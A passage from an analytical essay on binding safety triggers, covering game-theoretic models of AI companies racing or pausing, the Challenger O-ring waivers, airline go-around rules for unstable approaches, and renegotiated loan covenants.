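If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms race forever with a probability below 5 per cent. Little trust is needed because the example assumes an enormous danger that both firms understand. Anthropic had difficulty establishing whether its models were dangerous at all, which suggests that real firms may not share that understanding.

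Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make matters worse when trust is low. If both firms are due to stop on the same day, each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, and the sooner confirmation comes, the less it loses by doing so. At a trust level of about 8 per cent in the example, firms can agree to stop together only if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is under about seven months. For delays between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

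### Slowing down without stopping for good

Most safety triggers require a temporary pause. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can slow down, pause and restart. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. A firm "paces" when it advances at the speed of safety research.

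Suppose that racing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's, and that safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both pace themselves to match safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent, so racing together adds 5 points to each firm's growth. A firm that speeds up from that pace to top speed while its rival's speed stays the same gains 10 points.

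If the hazard rate is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety research, these two gains separate the paper's results. Below a hazard of 5 per cent a year, lasting joint pacing is impossible and both firms race. Above 10 per cent, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one of the paper's cases in this range, a leader that slows against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

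In the middle range, a badly written pledge can also hurt the firm that makes it. Suppose the hazard is 7 per cent and one firm binds itself to pace whatever happens. Its rival then races, because it gains 10 points of growth in exchange for a hazard of 7. If the first firm instead promises to pace only while its rival does, racing gains the rival just 5 points once the first firm has responded, so the rival prefers to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a policy of this kind, under which both firms race forever after either departs from pacing, can sustain pacing whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. Here the first firm's freedom to resume work restrains the rival, and a trigger with no exception for a rival's behaviour would remove that freedom.

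The threat works only if firms can detect departures from pacing in time. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead. In the illustration, with a discount rate of 15 per cent and a hazard of 6 per cent, pacing survives if rivals learn of new capabilities within about two years. If the hazard is 5.5 per cent, they must learn within about one year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay.

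In both papers the firms care only about their own profits. A 4 per cent yearly chance of disaster would not make the firms in the illustration slow down, however many other people the disaster harmed. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of harm to others. The calculation shows only when self-interest is enough to make firms slow down, and slowing down could be right in many other cases.

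### Promises that depend on the rival

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if named rivals do the same. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such promises among 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Each developer can work safely or skip the precautions to save money and move faster. The winner of each race takes a large prize, but a developer that skips the precautions may lose everything in a disaster.

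If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, it is better for the pair of developers when the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers end up working safely without any rule. Between 33 and 78 per cent, safe work would be better for both, but most developers end up working unsafely. A rule that punishes all unsafe work helps in this middle range if the punishment is effective. Below 33 per cent, the rule suppresses risks that are worth taking in the model.

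Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise to work safely. The promise binds only if both sides make it, and the other developer or an outside institution then slows down anyone who breaks it. Developers who refuse to promise face no punishment, and when risk is low, those who refuse and race win. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers promise, work safely if their rival has promised too, and race if it hasn't. They also punish rivals who break the promise. A rival gains nothing by refusing, because its opponent then races too. If punishment is weak or harms the punisher too much, some developers promise and then break it.

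The model favours risk-taking because it assumes that a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that caused it. This is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. Including harm to outsiders would widen the range in which safe work is better and make it more harmful to let developers opt out. Imitation among 100 developers may also be a poor guide to how a handful of companies that know each other well would behave.

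Conditional promises can also fail because each firm may wait for the other to move first. If two firms each promise to pause if the other does, both keep their promises even if neither pauses. A safety trigger tied to a public event can solve this problem by setting a common date to stop, provided that both firms agree the event has occurred. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping together at a known date took less trust than stopping first, about 9 per cent compared with 17 per cent in the example above.

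### How much one firm can achieve alone

In February 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing, as Qi reports. Gan (2026) quantifies this claim in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys all three businesses.

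In the main case, each developer puts 50 per cent of its computing power into this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint profit would cut the share to 0.06 per cent and the risk to 6 per cent. If only one developer adopts that share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction of 18 percentage points is about 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve.

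Most of this gain does not depend on persuading anyone. By Gan's formula, the risk would still fall to about 61 per cent if the other two developers did not react, because Gan assumes that each developer's research separately contributes a third of the hazard when all three work at the same pace. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so if two firms are equally advanced, one that slows down reduces the danger only if the other slows too. Kaplan's claim is more plausible if danger comes from the most advanced model anywhere than if every developer's experiments carry a separate risk.

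Rivals may also speed up when one developer slows down. Gan finds that after a small slowdown by one of three developers, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. In the main case, the prize is exactly three times that value. The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent full-speed risk from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces an assumed pace of research. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

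Gan's developers each choose one share for the whole period, so none of them can punish a rival later. Gan therefore concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three to adopt the common share would collapse, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain pacing because they watch and respond to one another. If companies can observe one another's research, Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide, and restraint by one firm may lead others to hold back too, which cannot happen when choices are fixed. If research stays hidden, Gan's pessimism about pledges is easier to defend. None of the models supports the claim that acting alone is always useless, though several give conditions under which it does little or backfires.

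### The alarm when both firms are bound

We now add the rival's choice to the alarm example. At high pressure, a pause costs the firm $80 million, of which $40 million is business lost to the rival. Suppose the firm would gain the same $40 million if it continued while its rival paused. As before, 30 per cent of alarms are real, and the firm bears $60 million of the harm from continuing past a real danger. The table shows the firm's own gain or loss in millions of dollars, assuming each firm's harm comes from its own project.

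| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | −40 | −80 |
| Firm continues, alarm false | +40 | 0 |
| Firm continues, alarm real | −20 | −60 |

If the rival is bound to pause at the same alarm, the cost of the firm's own pause falls from 80 back to 40, and the cost of being bound falls from 56 to 28.

If only the rival is bound to pause, the firm will still continue. At a real alarm, the firm does better by 20 if it continues than if it pauses, whatever the rival does, because a paused rival is easy to overtake. Yet each firm loses 60 if both continue and only 40 if both pause, so each has a selfish reason to accept a rule for real alarms that binds them both.

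False alarms make agreement harder. A trigger that pauses both firms at every alarm costs each firm 40 per alarm. If 30% of alarms are real, continuing costs each firm an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18, so two selfish firms would reject the trigger, even though continuing causes an average harm of 120 per firm when everyone's losses are counted. If an outside check costing each firm 5 per alarm lifts the pause when the alarm is false, the average cost to each firm falls to 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17, and both would narrowly prefer the trigger to continuing. If the check cost more than 6, somebody else would have to impose the rule.

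## Triggers that operators could set aside: the Space Shuttle and airline landings

The calculations so far have assumed that work stops when a binding trigger fires. NASA's rules for the Space Shuttle and the airlines' rules for landings both required this, but in practice the people who had to keep to the schedule could carry on, and they usually did. Their flights therefore show what happened when work continued after a trigger fired.

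### A launch constraint and six waivers

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), NASA classed these seals as "Criticality 1" from December 1982, meaning that they had no back-up and that their failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew.

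In July 1985, after a mission returned with a damaged secondary O-ring, which meant that the primary seal had failed, NASA placed a launch constraint on all later flights. This formally barred the Shuttle from flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed the constraint and could also waive it. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last mission. The constraint was not binding, because one project manager could lift it alone.

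NASA had people above Mulloy who could have acted as trigger holders. Before each launch, contractors certified their hardware in writing to project managers such as Mulloy. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, led a final review. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. Mulloy testified that everyone had known and that the review record would show it, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of review papers for the flight.

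Mulloy and his colleagues were willing to fly because they believed the joint could tolerate some erosion as long as it passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch, and each safe return seemed to support that belief. But six safe flights are weak evidence. If every flight had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance of six safe flights in a row. By the usual statistical standard, six successes rule out only a risk above about 39 per cent per flight.

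The record was even less useful for a cold day. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers learned that it might be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch the next morning. One of them, Robert Ebeling, later recalled that this was "way below our data base". Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, suggested alerting Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. The Commission found that nobody invited a safety representative to that day's teleconference. Thiokol's managers then reversed their advice, although their engineers still opposed launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

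### What a delay would have cost NASA

Waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm. NASA had already postponed the launch on 27 January because of high crosswinds, after discussing them for about half an hour. The whole mission management team dealt with the wind, but the managers at Marshall did not pass the warning about the O-rings on to that team.

Obeying the July constraint would have disrupted the schedule far more, because it might have grounded the Shuttle until engineers had repaired the joint. The stand-down after the accident gives a rough upper estimate of the delay. The National Academies reported that NASA announced a delay of 24 months from the date of the accident. At the 1985 rate of nine missions a year, that is 18 missions, though the time also had to cover an investigation and other repairs. The stand-down eventually lasted 32 months. Mulloy's waivers had let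 six missions fly on schedule, but NASA still had to stop and repair the joint after losing seven people and an orbiter.

Some of that delay would have happened even without a binding trigger. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved Challenger's launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. On that judgement, a faithful and informed manager would have waited too, so a binding trigger would have added no delay that morning. The six earlier flights are harder to judge. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who argued hardest for delay, testified that he had been comfortable with flying in conditions like those of past flights. A strict bar from July would have stopped the six flights as well as Challenger's. A binding minimum temperature of 53 degrees would have stopped Challenger's launch while still allowing launches in warm weather.

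NASA was trying to fly much more often, and in 1985 it published a projection of 24 flights a year by 1990. The Commission reported that nine missions were already straining the system, and a supporting report found that even the 1986 milestones would be difficult to meet. Grounding the Shuttle for months would have made the target even less realistic.

The pressure was partly commercial, but rivalry was probably not the main cause. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the Shuttle to launch satellites, and a customer facing a long delay could have looked elsewhere. In its recommendation on flight rates, reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the Commission attributed a "relentless pressure" to the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its principal launcher. This was nearly the opposite of competitive pressure, because it arose from NASA's customers at home having few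 alternatives. After the accident, the government moved most payloads that did not need a crew to other rockets, so the Shuttle lost much of the business that a pause had put at risk.

### The rule for unstable landings

An airliner approaching a runway too fast, too high or with its flaps wrongly set may run off the end. Most airlines therefore require the crew to break off an unstable approach, climb away and try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation-safety body, recommended criteria in 2000 that Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reprint. An approach is stable when all of these conditions hold:

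- The aircraft is on the correct flight path and needs only small changes in heading and pitch.
- Its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots above it.
- The landing gear and flaps are set for landing.
- It is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute, unless the crew has held a special briefing for a steeper descent.
- Engine power suits the aircraft's configuration and is not below the minimum for an approach.
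- The crew has finished all briefings and checklists.
- The aircraft meets any further limits for that type of approach, such as staying close to the beams of an instrument landing system.

The crew must meet these conditions by 1,000 feet above the airport when flying on instruments, or by 500 feet in good visibility. If the approach is unstable below that height, they must go around at once. Unlike Mulloy, they have no power to waive the rule, but they can break it by landing anyway.

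Blajev and Curtis cite studies in which 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable, and crews landed anyway in 95 to 97 per cent of those cases. So in every 1,000 approaches, crews made 33 to 39 landings that the rule forbids and only one or two of the required go-arounds.

### Why crews continue

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world for the project. It asked each pilot to recall a recent unstable approach and what the crew had thought and said before deciding whether to land or go around. Some pilots had done both after unstable approaches in the previous five years. Presage randomly assigned these pilots to describe either a landing or a go-around, so that differences between cautious and bold pilots would not explain the results.

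Among these pilots, those recalling a landing had seen much less danger at the time than those recalling a go-around. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the instability was, they rated it 2.36, compared with 4.20 for those who went around. The actual danger was often smaller too. Pilots who landed reported wind shear in 13 per cent of cases and a contaminated runway in 6 per cent, compared with 20 and 12 per cent for those who went around. To some extent, then, crews use their discretion over the rule as defenders of that discretion would hope, going around when conditions are worse.

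Pilots who landed said the schedule had little influence on them. On a four-point scale, they rated commercial pressure at 1.60 and pressure from colleagues at 1.81, well below their own experience at 2.68. They rated both pressures slightly higher than pilots who went around did, but rated direct company pressure no higher. These ratings rely on memory and self-assessment, and few professionals like to admit that a late connection influenced a landing. Still, compliance is about 3 per cent even though a go-around usually takes minutes and gives rivals almost no advantage, so a trigger can fail without much competitive pressure.

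Most of the pilots who continued described a normal landing, but the survey does not show that they were right to continue. On average they agreed that they should not have made the decision they did, scoring 4.15 out of 6, compared with 1.43 for pilots who had gone around. Fewer than half of those who continued had discussed a go-around. Blajev and Curtis write that in most such cases nobody decided to continue. That may go too far, since at least half of the pilots recalling these landings said they had personally made the decision.

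### How often continuing ends badly

Blajev and Curtis give no accident rate for unstable approaches that end in a landing, and they list the risk of such landings as a subject for future work. They estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. Their summary gets this figure by multiplying 65 per cent, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83 per cent, the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided. (An excursion is when an aircraft runs off the end or side of a runway.) But excursions were only about a third of all accidents, so avoiding 83 per cent of them would prevent only about 27 per cent of all accidents. Elsewhere they cite an analysis that found more than 80 per cent of all approach and landing accidents avoidable, which would support the 54 per cent figure. They acknowledge that such studies are somewhat subjective.

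In the Foundation's 16-year study, 48 per cent of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If about 3.5 per cent of landings follow an unstable approach, an excursion is roughly 25 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. The ratio is approximate because the two percentages come from different sets of flights, but a crew that continues an unstable approach is clearly taking a larger risk.

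The absolute risk can still be tiny. Suppose one landing in a million ends in an excursion. About one unstable approach in 73,000 would then end in one, and a pilot could ignore the rule for an entire career without seeing any harm. If a go-around cost $2,000 in fuel and delay, going around on every unstable approach would be worthwhile only if the average excursion did more than about $146 million of harm, and most do less. This calculation leaves out other accidents, such as hitting the ground short of the runway. It also averages mild instabilities with severe ones, so a rule for the severe cases could be well worth its cost even if a rule for all of them is not.

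Going around carries its own risks. Crews may lose control during the climb, descend into terrain or meet other traffic. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds from published investigations and judged 18 to be high risk, 25 moderate and 21 free of added risk. The sample was not random, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary flights. In 34 of the 43 risky cases, the danger came from how the pilots handled the manoeuvre. Crews' reports suggest that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit or running low on fuel.

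Pilots get little practice at go-arounds, since a short-haul pilot may fly only one or two a year and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around on about one approach in 340. Full compliance with the present rule would raise that rate more than tenfold. This would give pilots more practice, but it would also mean many more go-arounds from approaches that were probably safe to continue. Delaying the decision would not solve the problem, because crews had delayed it in 39 per cent of the high-risk events and only 8 per cent of the moderate ones.

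### Making the rule narrower

Blajev and Curtis propose requiring fewer go-arounds and strictly enforcing the remaining requirements. They would keep the checks at 1,000 and 500 feet but make the go-around compulsory at 300 feet.

| Height above the airport | Criteria of 2000 | Proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Go around if unstable on instruments | Gear and flaps should be set; continue if the aircraft can be stable by 500 feet |
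| 500 feet | Go around if unstable in any visibility | Aircraft should be stable; continue if it can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | Go around if unstable | Go around without hesitation if unstable |

The proposal allows only 10 knots above the reference speed instead of 20. The pilot who is not flying would also announce the aircraft's state at each height, even when nothing is wrong, so that silence no longer counts as approval. That pilot would repeat a warning until the crew corrects the fault.

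One reason for choosing 300 feet is the time engines take to respond. In an extreme case, with the engines idling and the aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet a minute, an airliner could fall 200 feet during the eight seconds that certification rules allow for the engines to deliver climbing power. A decision at 300 feet would leave 100 feet to spare. The other reason is pilot compliance. Pilots told Presage that an aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet but that they could still correct speed and descent rate at about 500. If a rule requires a go-around when pilots expect to fix the problem in time, they may learn to treat its warnings as false alarms.

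The evidence for this last step is suggestive but weak. Pilots who had only gone around agreed with company policy more than the other groups did, scoring 4.78 out of 6. But among pilots whom Presage randomly assigned to recall either a go-around or a landing, agreement was almost the same, at 4.29 and 4.24 respectively. So doubts about the policy do not explain why similar pilots comply on one day and not on another. Presage also did not vary the number of false alarms to see whether compliance changed. The Shuttle waivers fit the same pattern of people heeding warnings less after safe outcomes, but they are a single case.

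One objection is that the proposal rewards non-compliance. If crews ignore a limit for long enough, the industry moves the limit to suit them, and they may expect the same at 300 feet. Pilots also judge what is safe from landings that mostly went well, as Mulloy's team did from its flights. Blajev and Curtis compare the airlines' habits to the "normalization of deviance" behind the Challenger and Columbia disasters, in which an organisation comes to treat a departure from its rules as normal. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol eventually treated the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk.

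The objection would be decisive if pilots' preference were the only argument for 300 feet. The calculation of lost height is an independent reason, and a better one than any Mulloy had for launching in the cold. But it shows only that an aircraft can still climb away from 300 feet, not that crews will choose to. Many crews now continue below that height without recognising any need to go around, and lowering the compulsory point does not by itself change their behaviour.

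Blajev and Curtis also suggest letting crews adjust some limits before the descent begins. A company might require a go-around if the wheels have not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree in advance to allow ten seconds, provided the spare landing distance exceeded a set percentage. On a short, wet runway, they would confirm the seven-second limit. The crew must invoke this escape clause before the pressure to land peaks.

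The project's review committee wanted an operational trial before the Flight Safety Foundation adopted the new guidelines. In its *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a regional aviation meeting, the Foundation asked airlines for feedback on the recommendations. Four years later, in *Go-Around Decision-Making*, Albright reported on a briefing for business-jet pilots that still relied on the 2017 figure of 3 per cent. Repeating that figure does not show whether crews obey a lower limit more often. A proper test would compare airlines before and after the change, counting both unstable landings below 300 feet and go-arounds that went wrong.

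### Discretion that nobody chose

Mulloy left a waiver for each flight, while an airline crew that ignores the rule may leave only a trace in the flight data. In both cases, the people the trigger was meant to restrain regained their discretion, although nobody with authority over the rule had compared it with discretion and decided that discretion was better.

Airline managers also thought the rule was working better than it was. Presage surveyed them and analysed 128 replies. Only 27 per cent would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20 per cent, about seven times the true figure. Those who reported a rate from their own company's flight data gave an average of 44 per cent. Some of those companies may have done better than the industry, but the managers who answered were probably more interested in the problem than those who did not. Many monitoring programmes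 also report an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although the policy requires a go-around for a single breach.

A trigger that operators quietly set aside may therefore be worse than open discretion. If NASA had had no launch constraints, Moore and Aldrich might have asked Mulloy how he had judged the O-rings. With formal constraints and written certificates, they could instead rely on paperwork that showed no outstanding problems.

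Both NASA and the airlines could have kept some discretion while making its use visible. NASA could have required Aldrich's signature on each waiver, which would have put the O-ring record in front of him before the flight. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines install automatic alerts, set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Having to explain each unstable landing would make overriding the rule slightly more burdensome, as the theory of costly exceptions suggests. Stricter compliance is also possible, since a couple of airlines told the project that their crews obeyed the go-around rule nearly 100 per cent of the time.

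## Loan covenants: tight triggers that are renegotiated

A covenant is a condition that a borrower must meet until it repays the loan. Covenants protect lenders, not public safety, but thousands of firms have signed them and a large share have broken them, so economists can estimate what it costs to bind managers in advance. The Shuttle and airline records contain too little data for such an estimate. Covenants also differ from the Shuttle's launch constraint because a borrower can't waive them without the lender's consent.

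### A bad quarter

A financial covenant limits some figure in the borrower's accounts. A common one caps debt at a multiple of yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

Suppose a company owes $300 million and has earned $75 million over the past year, so its debt is 4 times its earnings. The covenant allows 4.5 times. After a bad quarter, earnings over the past year drop to $60 million and the ratio rises to 5. The company is now in breach, although it has paid every instalment on time. A fall in earnings of just over 11 per cent would have been enough to cause a breach. With earnings at $60 million, the company would have to repay $30 million to get back to the limit.

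A covenant breach gives the lender the same rights as a missed payment. It can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan and cancel any credit the company has not yet used. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009), a draft study of American listed companies, reports that lenders almost always waive the breach but ask for something in return. For example, Digital Generation Systems was over its debt limit on 30 September 2005 and had a waiver by 9 November. In exchange, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its capital spending limit and tightened the limits on its dividends. The company had very strong cash flows the following year.

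When a company breaches a covenant of this kind, the lender decides what happens next. After reviewing the business, the lender may let the company carry on, charge it more or restrict what it does. Unlike the triggers in the earlier examples, the covenant does not fix the action in advance, so a breach does not automatically stop the company from investing.

### Why lenders set the limit so close

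Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, examined private corporate loans in Dealscan, a commercial database. They found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires", and that firms breach them fairly often without being in financial distress.

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) uses a similar sample, built from loans made between 1994 and 2005. Some of these loans required a minimum current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) and others a minimum net worth. When the firms signed, their current ratios were on average 1.1 standard deviations above the minimum and their net worth only 0.7, where the standard deviation measures how much each firm's own figure normally varies. Ordinary fluctuations could therefore push a firm below the minimum, and 37 per cent of the firms with a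 current-ratio covenant and 31 per cent of those with a net-worth covenant breached it at some point.

Most of these breaches were not followed by a collapse. In Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), the published version of the draft, which covers all American non-financial companies that reported to the securities regulator between 1996 and 2008, 10 to 20 per cent of firms reported a breach in any year. In the draft, about 7 per cent of firms in breach disappeared through financial distress within a year, compared with 3 per cent of other firms. If a breach counts as a false alarm when the firm does not fail within a year, about 93 per cent were false alarms. That figure overstates the problem, since some firms may have survived because their lenders stepped in.

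Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, argues that borrowers accept such restrictive agreements because they can renegotiate them. Few managers would sign on these terms if every breach forced the company to repay its loan.

A small calculation shows why the possibility of a waiver changes where the limit should be. Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers are heading for serious trouble that will cost $40 million per firm unless their new investment is stopped. Stopping it costs $10 million per firm, troubled or healthy. A loose trigger fires for 5 of the troubled firms and no healthy ones. A tight trigger fires for all 10 troubled firms and 30 healthy ones. A lender can tell the two groups apart by reviewing each alarm, at a cost of $1 million per review.

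| Total cost in millions of dollars | Loose trigger | Tight trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stops at every alarm | 250 | 400 |
| Lender reviews each alarm and waives the false ones | 255 | 140 |

Without reviews, the tight trigger costs as much as having no trigger at all. With reviews, it is the best of the four arrangements as long as a review costs less than $3.75 million. Reviews don't improve the loose trigger because it has no false alarms to waive, and its losses come from the firms it misses.

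### How often the terms change

Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements between American listed firms and their lenders, signed from 1996 to 2005. They searched each borrower's later filings for the first change to the amount, interest rate or length of the loan, excluding changes that the original contract prescribed. Over 90 per cent of loans meant to last more than a year changed before they fell due. The amount moved by an average of $193 million, or 43 per cent of its original level, and the repayment date by about two years.

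Fewer than 18 per cent of these renegotiations were connected with a breach or a missed payment. In most of the others, the borrower wanted something the agreement ruled out, or could get better terms because its business or the credit market had improved. More than half ended with a larger loan. Roberts also counted later rounds and found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, about once every nine months.

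Lenders charge a fee for most amendments, and both sides spend time on them, but Roberts and Sufi describe direct costs such as legal fees as fairly small. Luneva (2025) estimated a model of covenant amendments and also found that they cost much less than leaving control with the wrong party, such as a lender who blocks a good investment or a manager who pursues a bad one. Yet in her estimate, the option to amend saves only about 2.3 per cent of the cost of misplaced control. This may be partly because the news that arrives after the contract is signed was only somewhat informative. Similarly, in the alarm example, freedom to decide later was worth nothing to a manager who learned nothing new. The estimate covers only amendments to covenants, and a lender who waives a breach can do other useful things, but it is a reason not to expect too much from renegotiation alone.

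### What a breach does to the firm

Firms in breach usually have falling sales or profits, so they would cut investment even without a covenant. In Chava and Roberts's sample of loans with a current-ratio covenant, average quarterly investment fell from 8.6 per cent of the firm's capital before the breach to 5.1 per cent after it. To estimate how much of such a fall the breach caused, Chava and Roberts compared firms close to the limit on either side. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a firm with $0.95 billion should be much like one with $1.05 billion, except that the first firm's lender can intervene.

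On this comparison, which covers both types of covenant, a breach lowers investment by about 1 per cent of capital per quarter, or 13 per cent of its earlier level. Most of the raw fall therefore seems to come from the firm's worsening business. Attributing the whole fall to the covenant would be the mistake of treating all the losses from a pause as the result of being bound to pause.

The method assumes that firms cannot choose which side of the limit they land on, but managers have some influence over their accounts. Dichev and Skinner mainly set out to test whether managers use that influence to avoid a breach, and they found clear evidence that they do. Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the test and broadly confirmed the result for the original period, although it was sensitive to how they grouped the data. Chava and Roberts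 allowed for signs of manipulated earnings, and their estimate held up. Dichev and Skinner's finding also matters for the design of triggers, because a threshold is less reliable when the person it constrains also prepares the figures.

Chava and Roberts warn against reading the fall in investment as either good or bad, since the lender may have stopped a wasteful project or a profitable one. But they find that the fall is concentrated where managers' incentives are likely to be worst. Investment fell by 2.1 per cent of capital in firms with a lot of spare cash and by 0.2 per cent in the others. It fell by 1.7 per cent where the firm was new to its lender and by 0.2 per cent where the two had a long history. Mariano and Tribo present evidence that creditors may even encourage investment after a breach if the firm has good growth opportunities. Ebsim, Lian and colleagues likewise conclude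 that breaches do not lead creditors to shrink firms indiscriminately.

Firms' later performance is better evidence of whether lenders intervene well. In the 2009 draft, Nini and colleagues found that cash flow fell for five quarters before a breach, then rose over the next three quarters by 5 per cent of assets at an annual rate. The chance that a firm would force out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 per cent a quarter to roughly 4 per cent just after the breach. Shareholders earned about 5 per cent a year more than on shares of similar risk. In the published version, Nini and colleagues conclude that creditors' actions increase the value of the average firm in breach.

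Nini and colleagues report that the usual tendency of firms to recover from a slump can't explain the rebound in cash flow. The share returns are even harder to explain this way, because investors who foresaw an ordinary recovery would already have bid up the price, though these shares may have carried some extra risk that the comparison missed. If the result is right, being bound left these firms better off on average than if their own managers had been free to choose. Comparing the results with what a faithful and informed manager would have achieved would be a stricter test, but nobody has observed such a manager.

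### The price of a covenant that never fires

A covenant can also restrain a manager who never breaches it, because she may turn down a good investment to stay clear of the limit. Adler studied limits on debt relative to earnings and found that firms further from the limit borrow and invest more. An increase of one standard deviation in the log of that distance is associated with an investment rate 0.2 percentage points higher. Adler also estimates that earnings covenants reduce investment about as much as collateral requirements do. Studies that only measure what happens after a breach miss this lost investment.

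Matvos (2013), in *Estimating the Benefits of Contractual Completeness*, took a different approach that should capture both kinds of cost. A firm that accepts a covenant in return for a lower interest rate must expect the covenant to cost it less than the interest it saves. Matvos used many such choices, and estimates of how much each covenant lowers the rate, to infer what covenants are worth to borrowers. The firms' net gain was larger than the spread on the loan, which is the interest they pay above a benchmark rate. On a loan with the average size ($450 million) and average spread (1.62 per cent) in Roberts and Sufi's sample, the spread would come to about $7.3 million a year.

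*Estimating the Benefits of Contractual Completeness* also reports that, once a firm has chosen its covenants, fine-tuning them adds little benefit. This would explain why so many contracts use standard wording. It also suggests that a trigger with a rough threshold can be worth having, at least where someone can correct it later. But the inference assumes that managers choose well for their firms, and it counts only the borrower's gains.

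### When lenders compete

In lending, competition puts pressure on the lender, who holds the trigger, as well as on the manager. A bank that insists on a tight covenant may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Lenders told Roberts and Sufi that more competition among lenders gives borrowers more bargaining power, since borrowers can repay most loans early without penalty and their threat to leave is credible.

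Murfin describes lenders abandoning financial covenants "en masse" during the easy credit of 2002 to 2006 and then setting tight ones again. Roberts and Sufi found a similar swing in renegotiation. Changes that went against the borrower peaked in 2001, and changes that favoured the borrower became seven times as common between 2002 and 2005. Some of this happened because borrowers were healthier, but Roberts and Sufi found that credit and share market conditions mattered about as much as the firm's own condition. So lenders become lenient partly because money is plentiful, which is little evidence that a particular borrower is safe.

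Between 1997 and 2016, the number of financial covenants in the average loan package for a listed American firm fell by about half, and the remaining covenants left more than twice as much room before a breach. The share of firms reporting a breach each year fell by nearly 70 per cent. Competition was probably not the only cause, because the mix of listed firms also changed, and many of the breaches that disappeared may have been false alarms that neither lenders nor borrowers wanted.

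Covenant-lite loans, which lack the regular tests, are common among heavily indebted companies. Ivashina and Vallée (2019), in *Weak Credit Covenants*, read 1,240 credit agreements from this market and found that clauses weakening the restrictions were as frequent as the restrictions themselves. Terms were weaker when more of the money came from nonbank lenders, and weaker still in leveraged buyouts, where investors buy a company mainly with borrowed money. Lenders received only modestly higher interest in return.

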